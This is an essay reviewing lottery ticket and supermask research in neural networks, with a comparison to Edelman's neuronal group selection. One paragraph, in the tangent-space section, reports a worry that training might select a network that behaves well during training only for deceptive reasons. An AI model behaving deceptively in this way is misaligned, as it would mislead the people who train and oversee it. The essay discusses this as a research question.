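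Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, used one random network for many tasks. Training a network on a new task usually makes it worse at earlier ones, because it overwrites the weights they depend on. To avoid this, they froze the random weights and learned a separate mask for each task. In one experiment, they divided ImageNet into 100 tasks with ten classes each and used edge-popup to find 100 masks for a single random ResNet-50. With the largest masks, the average accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 92.6% for 100 separately trained networks. The masks took up 195 megabytes and the trained networks more than 10,000. The random weights took up almost no space because they can be rebuilt from their random seed.

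Starting each new mask from the average of the earlier ones also improved the results. The weights were the same for every task, so only the masks could have carried anything useful from one task to the next.

A second experiment used up to 2,500 versions of the digit task, each with its own fixed shuffling of the image pixels. A mask that suits one shuffling would detect strokes in the wrong places under another. After learning 250 shufflings, the method still classified 94.9% of images correctly, even though it had to infer which shuffling had been applied to each image. The random network could hardly have been suited in advance to 2,500 arbitrary shufflings, so it must have been flexible enough for a mask to adapt it to each one.

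### How much information a mask can hold

If the random weights contain no information about the task, all of it must enter through the mask. Let W be the random weights, M the mask and D the training data, and let I(A; B) be the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. Then

I(W, M; D) = I(W; D) + I(M; D | W) = I(M; D | W) ≤ log₂(number of possible masks).

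The term I(W; D) is zero because the weights were drawn independently of the data. The remaining term is the information the mask adds about the data once we know the weights, and it can't exceed the number of bits needed to tell the possible masks apart.

There are about 2 raised to the power of 1,000,000 × H(0.1) masks that keep 10% of a million weights, where the binary entropy H(0.1) is 0.469. Such a mask can therefore hold about 469,000 bits, or 59 kilobytes. The correct labels of MNIST's 60,000 training images take only about 199,000 bits, so the mask could store them all twice. For the random Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights can hold up to about 61 million bits, almost three for every weight it keeps.

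These are upper limits, because many masks may do a task equally well, and finding any one of them would then take less information. If one mask in 1,000 worked, about ten bits would be enough. Nobody knows what fraction of masks work for a real task, but it must be tiny, since random masks leave a network performing at chance.

*No Free Prune* counts the information a mask contains about the training data toward a network's effective number of parameters. It proves that a sparse network's mask must depend heavily on the data for the network to fit noisy data robustly, meaning without large changes in output for small changes in input. The theory concerns networks whose remaining weights are also trained. In a supermask, those weights keep their random initial values, so only the choice of mask can fit the network to the data.

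### Finding the mask

Searching for a mask doesn't seem to be any easier than ordinary training, although it should be if the solution was already in the random network. Trying every mask is infeasible, since a computer that had tested a billion masks per second since the Big Bang would by now have covered all the masks of a network with only 88 weights.

Cleverer methods can't always succeed either, because of Malach and colleagues' hardness result. Freezing the weights moves the worst-case difficulty of learning into the search for the mask. In practice, finding a mask also takes about as much computation as training the weights, as both Wortsman and colleagues and *Double-Scoring* report.

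The practical methods also work much like training. Ordinary gradient descent changes a weight by −η · g · z, where g is the error signal. Edge-popup changes the connection's score by the same amount multiplied by the frozen weight w, or −η · g · w · z.

This signal lets a search gain much more information from each mask it tries. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ramanujan and colleagues, edge-popup ran for 100 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128, or about 39,000 steps, so it tried at most 39,000 masks. Testing 39,000 random masks and keeping the best would provide at most about 15 bits of information about the task, enough to decide whether to keep or remove 15 weights. Edge-popup gained much more from the same number of trials because each step provided information about every weight in the network.

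Genetic algorithms are an exception. They keep a population of candidates, score each one, and make new candidates by combining and randomly altering the best. *Finding Strong Lottery Ticket Networks with Genetic Algorithms* (2024) applied this method to masks and found strong tickets without training weights or computing gradients. On small two-class tasks, these subnetworks were smaller and more accurate than those found by the leading gradient-based method. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025), a follow-up, describes the usual methods as "pseudo-training algorithms", which fits edge-popup well. A genetic algorithm can get past the 15-bit limit because it builds each generation from the best of the last, so the gains add up. But two-class problems are much simpler than ImageNet, and it is unclear whether testing whole masks would still work with tens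 of millions of weights.

### When choosing becomes building

The argument also assumes a clear difference between choosing a weight and changing it. Aladago and Torresani (2021), in *Slot Machines*, tested a method that falls between the two. They kept every connection and gave each one K fixed random values, with a score for each value. Each connection used its highest-scoring value, and gradient descent updated the scores as in edge-popup.

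With K = 1, each connection has only one random value, so there is nothing to choose and the network performs at chance. A mask over one frozen value amounts to K = 2 with one value fixed at zero. Aladago and Torresani tried this with Conv-6 on CIFAR-10 and got 76% accuracy with 49% of the weights at zero. With two random values for each connection and no fixed zero, accuracy rose to 83%. With eight values, Conv-6 did better than the same network after ordinary training, but larger K brought no further gain. For the digit network, accuracy rose from 97.0% with two values to 98.2% with eight.

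Each doubling of K adds one bit of choice per connection. Ordinary trained weights can be measured on the same scale, because a computer can store only a limited number of different values for each weight.

| What each connection can be | Number of choices | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen value, kept or removed | 2 | 1 |
| One of 8 frozen random values | 8 | 3 |
| One of 64 frozen random values | 64 | 6 |
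| Any 8-bit weight | 256 | 8 |
| Any 32-bit weight | about 4.3 billion | 32 |

With eight random values between −1 and 1 to choose from, neighboring values are about 0.22 apart on average. With 64, they are about 0.03 apart, so a weight can end up close to the value ordinary training would have given it, provided that value lies in this range. The table shows no obvious point at which choosing among random values becomes building a solution.

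It is hard to draw the line at masks, where each connection has only two options, because Aladago and Torresani point out that pruning a larger network could in principle produce any of their networks. Extra layers that pass signals on unchanged would make each of the K values the weight of a separate connection, and the mask would remove all but the chosen one.

The same trick works for ordinary training. Suppose we replace each connection with eight frozen ones whose weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. A mask can then give the connection any multiple of 1/256 from 0 to 255/256. For example, keeping only 1/4 and 1/8 gives 0.375. Eight more connections with the negatives of these weights cover the values below zero. Every trained network with weights of this precision is therefore also a masked version of a larger frozen network. These frozen weights aren't random, but the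 argument from existence to selection relies only on the weights staying fixed. If that argument were sound, all training on a computer would just reveal what was already there.

Aladago and Torresani also tried selecting weights from among the random values first and then training the selected weights by gradient descent. For Conv-4 and Conv-6, this gave higher accuracy than ordinary training with the same total compute. For VGG-19, the gradient descent step raised accuracy from 91.7% to 92.1%, but ordinary training from scratch reached 92.6%. Running selection for longer before the switch gave higher accuracy afterward, so selection was useful preparation for ordinary training.

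### How few values are enough

Several experiments suggest that the solution isn't in the particular random numbers, because networks with very few different numbers can still do well. Edge-popup did best on ImageNet when every weight in a layer was either c or −c. Aladago and Torresani also tested a version in which all the connections chose from the same K random values. It failed with K = 2 and its results varied a lot from run to run, but with a large enough K it did quite well, though not as well as when each connection had its own values.

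Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of different values much further in *Parameter-Efficient Masking Networks*. They filled whole networks by repeating a short list of random numbers and learned a mask over the result, using edge-popup's method. They tested a vision Transformer and a convolutional network called ConvMixer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy declined only slightly as the list became shorter, and fell clearly only when the list was about one ten-thousandth as long as the largest layer. Wider and deeper networks lost less accuracy than smaller ones.

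Ramanujan and colleagues mention a more extreme case: Gaier and Ha's networks, whose weights all have the same value. These networks reached about 92% accuracy on MNIST whatever that value was. Gaier and Ha built up the connections instead of masking a fixed network, but their result shows how much a pattern of connections can do without any differences between the weights.

Edge-popup's accuracy drops sharply if the spread of the random weights is wrong. But having a supply of positive and negative weights of a suitable size matters much more than which particular values are drawn, so the random weights are closer to raw material than to a finished solution.

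### Does biology work the same way?

A defender of selection can accept that all the information comes from the mask, because the same is true of natural selection. An antibiotic may kill most of the bacteria in an infection and leave a few that already happened to be resistant. The drug did not influence which mutations those bacteria had. Information about the drug enters the population only through which bacteria survive, but this does not mean that the drug created their resistance.

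I think this is a good answer to the objection about information. It means we can't use the source of the information to decide whether a process is selection. We have to ask whether working variants existed beforehand and whether something tested them before choosing among them. On these questions, the comparison with biology is less favorable to supermasks.

A resistant bacterium is a complete organism that already survives the drug. By contrast, a subnetwork's weights are present in the random network, but the subnetwork doesn't compute anything by itself until masking, because the signals from all the other weights mix with its own. The neuron with three weights outputs −0.4 before masking and 0.8 only after the mask removes the weight of −1.2.

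Edge-popup also chooses masks without testing them first. In the three-weight example, it started with the mask (1, 1, 0), measured the error and used the error's slope to switch to (1, 0, 1). It never compared the two or tried (0, 1, 1), the only other mask that keeps two weights. In natural selection, mutations arise whether or not they will help, and the environment tests them afterward. In edge-popup, the error determines which mask comes next, which is closer to what Edelman called instruction.

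The genetic algorithms come much closer to selection. They score whole masks and keep the best, and the random changes to a mask don't depend on its errors. For the small tasks on which they work, "selection" seems a fair description, even though most of the final masks probably weren't in the first population and arose through many rounds of change.

Wortsman and colleagues also use something like selection, but only after gradient descent on the scores has produced the masks. To decide which task an image belongs to, their method first gives all the learned masks an equal share in a blended network. It then computes which mask's share it should raise to make the network's answer most confident, and uses that mask alone. The method therefore selects among complete, working subnetworks. It has trouble with harder and less uniform tasks, where a wrong mask can give a more confident answer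 than the right one.

Whether learning a mask counts as selection depends on how the search works, not only on whether the weights stay fixed. The supermasks that perform well on ImageNet came from gradient searches, which I would describe as training with one adjustable bit per weight.

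## Does ordinary gradient descent favour subnetworks that started well?

Edge-popup and the other mask searches look for a good subnetwork, while ordinary training adjusts all the weights at once to lower the loss, without a mask. The theorems on strong lottery tickets hold for random networks without any training, so they don't show what SGD does in a dense network (one that has all its weights).

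Frankle and Carbin conjectured, without testing it, that SGD mainly trains a subset of well-initialized weights and that larger networks contain more such subsets. This lottery ticket conjecture goes further than their lottery ticket hypothesis, which claims only that a winning ticket exists and could have been trained alone. They also left open whether SGD needs a winning ticket to reach a given accuracy and whether having one is enough.

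Many people have since treated the conjecture as an established result. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, collected more than 30 passages from papers and teaching material that use the lottery picture, some of which present it as a finding backed by evidence. They suspect that the name contributed to this and suggest the neutral name "trainable subnetworks hypothesis". *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an online review, uses "lottery ticket hypothesis" to mean the conjecture, because others seemed to use it that way.

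A ticket that trains well alone may not have been responsible for the full network's performance, because its weights need not end at the same values in both cases. Evci and colleagues found that tickets in two networks returned to the basin of the pruning solution, so the difference may be small there. But that doesn't show that the ticket would have learned the same thing in the full network if it had started badly.

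### What dense training does to the surviving weights

If tickets succeeded because their weights started near the solution, those weights should move less in training than the rest. In Frankle and Carbin's dense network for classifying digits, the ticket weights moved more, which counts against that explanation.

The weights' movement during training fits selection of a starting point, in which training changes the well-placed weights, better than strict selection, in which they keep their initial values. But magnitude pruning favors weights that move away from zero, wherever they started. If two weights both start at 0.1, and training moves one to 0.6 and the other to 0.05, pruning keeps the first.

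A better test would use initial values to predict which weights survive. Survivors had usually started further from zero, but not in the first hidden layer when the researchers trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight. In that layer, the survivors' initial values had the same distribution as the whole layer's. The layer contains 235,200 of the network's 266,200 weights, so initial size barely predicted survival for 88% of the weights. With plain SGD at a high learning rate, survivors in every layer tended to have started further from zero.

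After pruning, each neuron kept roughly the same share of its incoming connections, but with Adam some neurons kept far more outgoing connections than others. Frankle and Carbin took this as a hint that some features are much more useful than others. In the input layer, the unevenness probably reflects the uninformative edges of the images. In the hidden layers, the neurons with many surviving connections may have started out useful or become useful during training, and a mask taken at the end can't distinguish these cases.

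Tickets also transfer to new settings. According to the online review *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Morcos and others found that a ticket from one dataset and optimizer still trained well on a different dataset or with a different optimizer. Another online review, *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, describes how Chen and others adapted tickets to deeper networks of the same family by copying layers, and to shallower ones by dropping layers. These tickets must therefore have some property that is not specific to the original training setup, although every one of them began with a mask from a trained network.

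### Putting a ticket back into a larger network

If SGD finds and trains a winning ticket, a network that contains one should succeed. Martinelli and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks. In each pair, a teacher with four hidden neurons produces the correct outputs, and a student of the same size has to learn to imitate it. Some random starts led to essentially perfect imitation, with a loss below 10⁻²⁰, and they defined these starts as winning tickets.

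They then built larger students in which four neurons started with the weights of a winning ticket and the additional neurons started with ordinary random weights. With one additional neuron, only about 65% of the students succeeded, although the four neurons had succeeded from the same weights when trained alone.

The extra neuron can interfere with the ticket's training because each weight's gradient depends on the whole network's error. Suppose the correct output is 0.8 and the ticket alone produces 0.2. Trained alone, the ticket would learn to raise its output. If the extra neuron adds 1.0, the network's output is 1.2, and gradient descent lowers the ticket's output instead. For training to succeed, the extra neuron must also stop disturbing the result by the end.

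Perfect imitation is a stricter standard than image classification, so the researchers also tested winning tickets of Conv-6 on CIFAR-10. They restored a random share of the removed connections and chose their initial values to turn the ticket's first gradient as far as possible from the one it would have alone. They then trained the network normally. Accuracy fell at both moderate and high sparsity. The experiment shows that surrounding weights can interfere with a ticket's training, but these values were chosen to do harm, and random ones may seldom have this effect.

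The argument about size is weaker. If each subnetwork were an independent attempt and one success were enough, a network with N subnetworks would fail with probability at most p₀ᴺ, where p₀ is the failure rate of a single subnetwork. Eight hidden neurons contain 70 groups of four, so if a four-neuron network failed 90% of the time, the eight-neuron network would fail at most 0.06% of the time. Counting subsets of connections instead of groups of neurons makes the predicted failure rate even lower. Five neurons with three connections each contain five groups of four neurons, but 455 subsets of 12 connections.

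Martinelli and colleagues estimated p₀ by training 4,000 four-neuron students, then measured how often wider students failed. Failures became rarer with width, but far more slowly than either way of counting predicts. The 70 groups overlap, and at most two can be chosen that share no neurons. Two independent attempts would both fail 81% of the time in the example above, and even groups that share no neurons change each other's gradients.

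These experiments rule out a literal lottery but not the weaker conjecture that a good start improves a subnetwork's chances within the larger network. If that conjecture is right, the benefit of a larger network would depend on how the quality of starts varies. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* reports an argument by Abram Demski that if quality follows a normal distribution, the benefit grows slowly with size. The best of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million only about 4.9. If a few starts are far better than the rest, the gains could be larger. Harder tasks may also need larger tickets, which would reduce the number of candidates.

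### Another reason why size helps

Martinelli and colleagues explain the success of large networks without appealing to subnetworks. A small network can get stuck in a poor local minimum, a point from which every small change raises the loss. Adding a neuron adds new directions in weight space, which they call escape dimensions. If moving along one of them lowers the loss, the minimum becomes a saddle point, which gradient descent can leave. They also argue that poor minima become rarer relative to good ones as networks widen.

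Copying a neuron can create a new direction in which to lower the loss. Suppose we replace a hidden neuron with two identical copies, each with half its output weight, so the network computes the same function as before. If one copy's input weight rises and the other's falls by the same amount, the two changes cancel to a first approximation. With a smooth activation function, the remaining effect changes the shape of their combined response in a way the single neuron generally could not. If that change lowers the loss, a network that was stuck can improve again.

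The one-neuron network that Gadhikar and Burkholz studied fits this account well, since its nine useless inputs helped the useful weight cross zero. The dense network learned the task, but the pruned subnetwork could not have learned it from its initial weights. In this case, SGD produced a working subnetwork with the help of weights that the final network didn't need, rather than finding one that was already well initialized.

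A commenter on *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* defends the parallel search differently, arguing that a large network encodes many candidate circuits that share parts, and that SGD improves them all at once, which is much faster than trying each separately. That may well be true, but the sharing that makes the search fast also means the candidates don't succeed or fail independently, so their chances can't be calculated as if they were separate lottery tickets.

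According to the same review, Daniel Filan proposed testing the conjecture by comparing the subnetworks that IMP finds after training with those that a mask search finds without training the weights. If the two were nearly identical, that would be strong evidence that SGD finds subnetworks that were already good. The FashionMNIST experiments in *Double-Scoring* suggest that they differ, because edge-popup's masks worked much better with the untrained weights than IMP's did. Filan also advised caution, because training takes a long time and many different networks succeed at the same task.

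### Wide networks whose weights barely move

How much a network builds during training depends partly on its width and on how its output scales with width. Consider a network with one input x and m hidden neurons:

f(x) = s · Σᵢ aᵢ max{wᵢx, 0}.

The weights start at random with a typical size of about 1, and s is a fixed factor that keeps the output from growing with m. Suppose training must raise the output by 1 and changes each of the m neurons' terms by the same amount d. The output then changes by s · m · d, so d must be 1/(sm).

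| Hidden neurons (m) | Change per neuron if s = 1/√m | Change per neuron if s = 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

With s = 1/√m, a very wide network can learn while its weights hardly move. Researchers call this lazy training. With s = 1/m, each neuron has to change substantially at any width, so the network learns new features, meaning that its hidden neurons come to respond differently to inputs. The usual initializations, which draw smaller weights in wider networks, roughly correspond to 1/√m. But real networks have finite width and often train with large steps, so they can still change their features.

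When the weights move only a little, a linear approximation describes the network well:

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σⱼ Δθⱼ · ∂f/∂θⱼ,

where θ₀ is the initial weights and Δθⱼ is the change in weight j. Take a single neuron with a = 1, w = 0.5 and x = 2, whose output is 1. If both weights rise by 0.01, the output becomes 1.0302 and the approximation gives 1.03. If both rise by 1, the output becomes 6 and the approximation gives only 4. In the lazy regime, the slopes ∂f/∂θⱼ act as fixed features that the random initialization determines, and training only decides how much of each to add.

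The networks in the first lottery ticket experiments were not lazy, meaning that their weights did more than barely move during training. If the weights had hardly moved, nearly the same ones would have been smallest before and after training, so pruning at either time would have produced nearly the same mask. But on the digit network, pruning before training gave much worse subnetworks than pruning after it.

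### Training as a choice among nearby functions

John Wentworth, in *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, used the linear approximation to propose a different kind of ticket. He was responding to a strong version of the conjecture, which he credits to Daniel Kokotajlo, in which a random network already contains a subnetwork that is decent at the task, and training strengthens it and weakens the others. Wentworth found this implausible for complicated abilities. He thought random networks might contain something as simple as an edge detector, but that there are far too many possible functions for one to contain a working dog detector by chance.

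One commenter objected that, according to the theorems on strong lottery tickets, the random network need only be slightly larger than the circuit it contains. Wentworth replied that such a circuit detects dogs only after a mask has disconnected everything else. Before that, none of its neurons responds to dogs in particular, so SGD would not strengthen them for that purpose. Another commenter suggested a middle ground, in which no single neuron detects dogs but some weighted sum of neurons does. Gradient descent could easily find such a sum, so the useful material at initialization need not be a finished dog detector.

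In Wentworth's version, the tickets are all the functions that the linear approximation can produce, a set called the tangent space. The random initialization fixes this set, and each training example adds equations that the weight changes Δθ must satisfy. In Frankle and Carbin's VGG-19, 50,000 images with ten outputs each would give 500,000 equations for 20 million unknown weight changes, so many solutions could fit the data equally well. Wentworth proposes that SGD effectively picks one of them at random. The proposal relies on work by Mingard and others, who found that related models account for most of the performance of large networks.

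A commenter defending this idea on *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* said that all versions of it describe "a selection process rather than a construction process". In the tangent-space version, the features exist before training, and the data determine how to combine them. But fitting a straight line to data also chooses one line from all possible lines, and the slope it calculates did not exist beforehand. Lazy training likewise calculates the changes to the weights by solving equations, so it is selective only in that its features are fixed.

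These writers care about the distinction because it bears on AI safety. Demski worried that if all candidates exist at initialization and training picks at random among those that score perfectly, it would be as likely to pick a network that behaves well in training for deceptive reasons as any other. If training instead builds its solution step by step, such a network would first have to develop. The worry therefore depends on whether the linear approximation describes real training.

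*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* mentions a direct test that Vanessa Kosoy proposed, which is to compare the result of ordinary training with the best function in the tangent space. For squared error, finding that function only requires solving one large system of linear equations. Commenters on the piece doubted that the tangent-space approximation holds for recent language models, and one pointed to evidence that it does substantially worse than ordinary training even for simple fully connected networks.

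Stability experiments support the same conclusion. If a network's output were linear in its weights, a standard loss such as squared error would form a single bowl, and the loss halfway between two solutions could never exceed the average of their losses. Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of each larger network from the same initialization and found that error at weights between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. Those networks must have moved well outside the region where the linear approximation holds.

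### Lucky neurons in a parity task

Some tasks can't be solved with any practical set of fixed features. In a sparse parity task, each input consists of n numbers that are either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them, but the learner doesn't know which k. With k = 2, the answer might be x₁x₂, whatever the other numbers are.

Different parity functions are uncorrelated over all possible inputs. N fixed features can therefore explain, on average, at most N/C(n, k) of the variation in a parity function, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k relevant inputs from n. With n = 100 and k = 5, there are about 75 million choices. A lazy network with one million weights has about a million fixed features, so it could explain at most about 1.3% of the variation on average, even with unlimited data. Yehudai and Shamir proved the same kind of limit for random features,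 and their limit also applies to pruning whole neurons.

A network that learns its features needs only two hidden neurons for x₁x₂, because

x₁x₂ = max{x₁ + x₂, 0} + max{−x₁ − x₂, 0} − 1

whenever both inputs are 1 or −1. The difficulty lies in getting a neuron to respond to the right two inputs.

Suppose a network has 21 inputs, and each hidden neuron starts with a weight of 1 on three randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest. If the network's output is near zero and a neuron's output weight is positive, the first step of gradient descent changes the neuron's weight on each input xᵢ in proportion to the average of y · xᵢ over all examples, where y is the correct answer. Examples on which the neuron is inactive count as zero. The table gives these averages.

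| Inputs the neuron starts with | Share of neurons | Average for each weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both relevant, one irrelevant | 1.4% | +0.25 for both relevant inputs, −0.25 for the irrelevant one |
| One relevant, two irrelevant | 25.7% | +0.25 for the missing relevant input, 0 for all others |
| Three irrelevant | 72.9% | 0 for every input |

Training strengthens the correct weights of a neuron in the top row and shrinks the useless one. It adds the missing connection to a neuron in the middle row, much like the near misses that Bebchuk and Shavit saw in their logic networks. A neuron in the bottom row receives no useful gradient at the start. The initial random connections therefore determine which neurons can begin to learn, but even the best-placed neurons must change to do the task well.

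Width helps here because, as in the lottery picture, a wider network is more likely to contain a lucky neuron. The chance of having at least one neuron from the top row is 13% with 10 neurons, 76% with 100 and 99% with 300. These figures are exact because each neuron's starting connections are drawn independently. They cover only whether a lucky neuron exists, while the teacher-student experiment tested whether training then succeeds.

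A lucky initialization can also reduce the amount of data needed. A gradient averaged over real examples includes random noise, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. It takes about 128 examples for a gradient of 0.25 to be four times as large as the noise. A neuron that starts with equal weights on all 21 inputs has a gradient of only 0.088 for the relevant inputs, so it needs about 1,030 examples to reach the same ratio. Every neuron that starts this way has the same weak gradient, so the network can do without a lucky neuron if it has about eight times as much data.

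Both routes require far more resources as the task grows. With 100 inputs, five of them relevant, a neuron that starts with ten random connections is connected to all five about once in 300,000 draws. For neurons connected to every input, the number of examples required grows roughly as n to the power of k − 1, where n is the number of inputs and k is the number of relevant ones. Parity is an extreme case, because no relevant input is useful without the others. In photographs, a neuron that detects part of a pattern may help a little.

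### How a small head start can grow

Outside parity tasks, SGD can still favor good starts when a solution depends on weights that multiply each other. Consider a network that has to output 1 and computes

f = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

Suppose gradient descent trains f = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ towards a target of 1, with u₁ and v₁ starting at 0.1 and u₂ and v₂ at 0.01. With very small steps, each weight changes at a rate equal to its partner times the remaining error, 1 − f. The two weights in each pair are equal, so at any moment all four weights grow by the same percentage. The first pair's weights therefore stay ten times larger than the second pair's, and their product stays 100 times larger. When f reaches 1, the first pair contributes about 99% of the output, so pruning the second pair removes only about 1%.

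This is close to what the conjecture describes. SGD trained both pairs, but the one with the better start ended up producing nearly all of the output. The second pair would also have reached 1 if trained alone, but later. It stopped growing because the first pair removed the error that drove its growth.

The effect disappears without the multiplication. In the three-weight neuron with inputs of 1, ordinary training raised every weight by 0.4, whatever its starting value. The effect is also weak in the lazy regime, where many large terms share a small correction and training ends before any of them gains much on the others. Whether gradient descent favors subnetworks that started well therefore depends on the network's depth, width and initial weight size. No experiment has measured how strong this preference is in a large network.

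*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes how Neel Nanda used a similar idea to explain why some abilities appear suddenly. His example is the induction circuit in Transformers, a pair of attention heads. One passes on information about the previous word, and the other uses it to find an earlier copy of the current word and repeat what came next. Each head lowers the loss only if the other is present, so it is unclear how gradient descent could start building either.

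An untrained network may already contain a head that attends evenly to all earlier words, so the second head has slightly useful input from the start. As either head improves, the gradient for the other grows, and the pair can develop rapidly after a long period with little visible progress. Nanda proposed this while studying grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. He acknowledged that other explanations are possible. His explanation assumes that the conjecture is true, so grokking can't count as evidence for it.

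Evan Hubinger offered a similar explanation for double descent, in which accuracy on new examples gets worse as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then improves again as the network grows further. He suggested that SGD has to use the whole network near that size, but can concentrate on the winning tickets in a larger one. He presented this as speculation, and it also requires SGD to find the tickets. Jeffares and van der Schaar caution that, in many prominent cases, there is little evidence that phenomena such as grokking, double descent and lottery tickets occur in real applications.

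## How close is this to Edelman's selection among neuronal groups?

Edelman argued that brains learn by selection, even though they learn largely by changing the strength of connections, as artificial networks do. If he was right to call this selection, the large weight changes in ordinary training don't by themselves count against a selectionist account of artificial networks.

### The theory of neuronal group selection

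Two observations led Edelman to his theory. Individual nervous systems differ far more than an engineer could tolerate in a machine that has to work reliably. The world also does not come divided into labeled objects, so a newborn animal has to work out which sights and sounds belong together. Edelman concluded that the differences between brains are the raw material for selection, not defects. In his 1987 book, quoted in *Determination through Universals* (2013), he called the brain "a selective system more akin in its workings to evolution than to computation".

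The unit of selection is the neuronal group, a collection of hundreds to thousands of neurons with strong connections to one another. Edelman proposed three mechanisms:

- Developmental selection supplies the variants. Genes don't specify every connection. Cells divide, migrate and die partly by chance, and their branches grow and retract, so the fine wiring differs in every individual. The result is a primary repertoire of many variant groups in each brain region.
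- Experiential selection chooses among them. As the animal behaves, some populations of synapses (the connections between neurons) strengthen and others weaken, without major changes in anatomy. Groups that responded well to a signal become more likely to respond to similar ones later, and they form the secondary repertoire.
- Reentry coordinates the results. The brain has many maps, such as separate visual areas for color, motion and form. Groups in different maps constantly exchange signals in both directions, which ties together their responses to one object without a master map.

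Selection also needs a criterion, which Edelman called value. His team built it into Darwin III, a simulated creature with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm. One of its values was that seeing is better than not seeing. Whenever something strongly stimulated the center of the retina, the simulation strengthened the synapses that had recently been active. Darwin III learned to follow moving objects with its eye and reach for them. When the team removed the value networks, Darwin III's behavior no longer converged. Edelman stressed that the strengthening did not depend on "any measure of error supplied by an external observer or device". According to *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020), the equivalent signals in real brains are chemicals that nuclei beneath the cortex spread widely across it.

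### Changed weights can still be selection

Edelman's experiential selection works by changing the strengths of connections. He described it as the "differential amplification" of synapses and contrasted it with natural selection, which works through differences in reproduction. Strict selection, in which a mask leaves every kept weight at its initial value, is therefore a much narrower idea than his. The weights in Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights, which counts against strict selection but not against Edelman's kind.

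An equation by the theorist George Price makes the difference precise. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, used it to analyze Edelman's theory because it covers any kind of selection, including kinds without reproduction. Suppose each item in a collection has a trait t, and a is the amount of that item afterward relative to the amount before. Then

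(average of a) · (change in the average of t) = cov(a, t) + average of (a · change in t).

The covariance cov(a, t) measures selection and is positive when items with a high t become more common. The last term measures how much the items themselves changed. For the neuron with weights 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, let t be the value of a weight, and let a be 1 if the weight stays and 0 if learning removes it.

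| What learning does | Output | Selection term | Change term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Removes −1.2 and 0.3, raises 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Raises all three weights by 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |

By this measure, masking is entirely selection, while gradient descent is entirely change. For neuronal groups, however, Fernando and colleagues treat a group's pattern of connections as its trait and its probability of activation as its amount, so strengthening a group increases its amount without changing its trait.

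We can do something similar for the neuron by treating each weight's sign as its trait and its size as the amount. Gradient descent takes the weights to 0.9, −0.8 and 0.7. None of the signs change, but the positive weights' share of the total size rises from 40% to 67%, so the change term is zero and the selection term accounts for the whole rise. Whether this training run is all selection or no selection therefore depends on what counts as a variant.

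This freedom makes the selectionist reading easy to defend but weakens it. Francis Crick, a prominent critic of Edelman, accepted that strengthening synapses could count as selection but observed that "this would describe almost all theories of neural nets". A selectionist account of training is informative only if it specifies which features of the random network must survive.

One possible test is whether weights keep their initial signs, because a weight that keeps its sign and grows is a plausible case of amplification. The ImageNet subnetworks that Gadhikar and colleagues examined fail this test, since their final signs matched the initial ones no more often than chance. In the dense Transformers that Sakai and Ichikawa trained, most weights kept their signs, so the selectionist reading fits them better.

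Crick raised a similar problem about Edelman's simulation of the part of the cortex that handles touch. The simulation began with a confused mass of connections and ended with fairly distinct groups. Crick thought this change was too extreme to call group selection and suggested "group formation" instead. Fernando and colleagues concede the point but reply that selection among groups can begin once the groups have solidified. The rewinding experiments can be read in a similar way, with the first few hundred training steps helping to form the candidate subnetworks and later training selecting among them.

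### The random network as a repertoire

A random initialization has much in common with a primary repertoire. It exists before training, differs between networks with the same architecture, and contains far more connections than the trained network needs.

Edelman's primary repertoire is only partly random, because neural activity already influences which structures survive development. Its connections therefore depend on one another, while a network's initial weights are independent draws. In this respect a network at the rewinding point is a closer match than one at initialization, because its weights have adjusted to each other. The match is imperfect, since the early training steps that made rewinding work mostly used the images and labels of the final task.

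Selection also needs more than one variant that can do the job. Biologists use the term degeneracy for different structures producing the same result. The classic example is the genetic code, in which several triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes Eve Marder's work on a small circuit that produces a rhythm. Two simulated versions with completely different synapses and ion channels generated the same firing pattern, and recordings showed that real animals with different circuits also produce the same rhythm. According to *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, Edelman regarded degeneracy as both a precondition and an inevitable result of natural selection.

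Random networks are degenerate in this sense, at least at the level of single weights. Twenty random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, and on average about 4,500 of them add up to within 0.01 of a target weight such as 0.37. If only one subset could approximate the target, a random network would almost never contain a strong lottery ticket.

Whole networks also show degeneracy. The ResNet-50s that Evci and colleagues pruned separately reached almost the same accuracy in different ways. But they started from different random weights, so they are more like different animals with different circuits. Edelman's theory requires several suitable variants within one brain, and it is less clear how many winning tickets a single network contains. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't add any, because the reordered circuit has the same structure.

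*Multistability and metastability* describes multifunctionality, a complement to degeneracy in which one structure plays many roles. The random network for which Wortsman and colleagues learned up to 2,500 masks is an extreme artificial case.

### Signed corrections and value signals

Gradient descent differs from Edelman's theory most clearly in the signal that drives learning. It gives each neuron that receives weighted inputs its own error signal, with its own sign and size, so each image produces 410 signals in the digit network. In Darwin III, one value signal reached many synapses, and their recent activity determined which of them changed.

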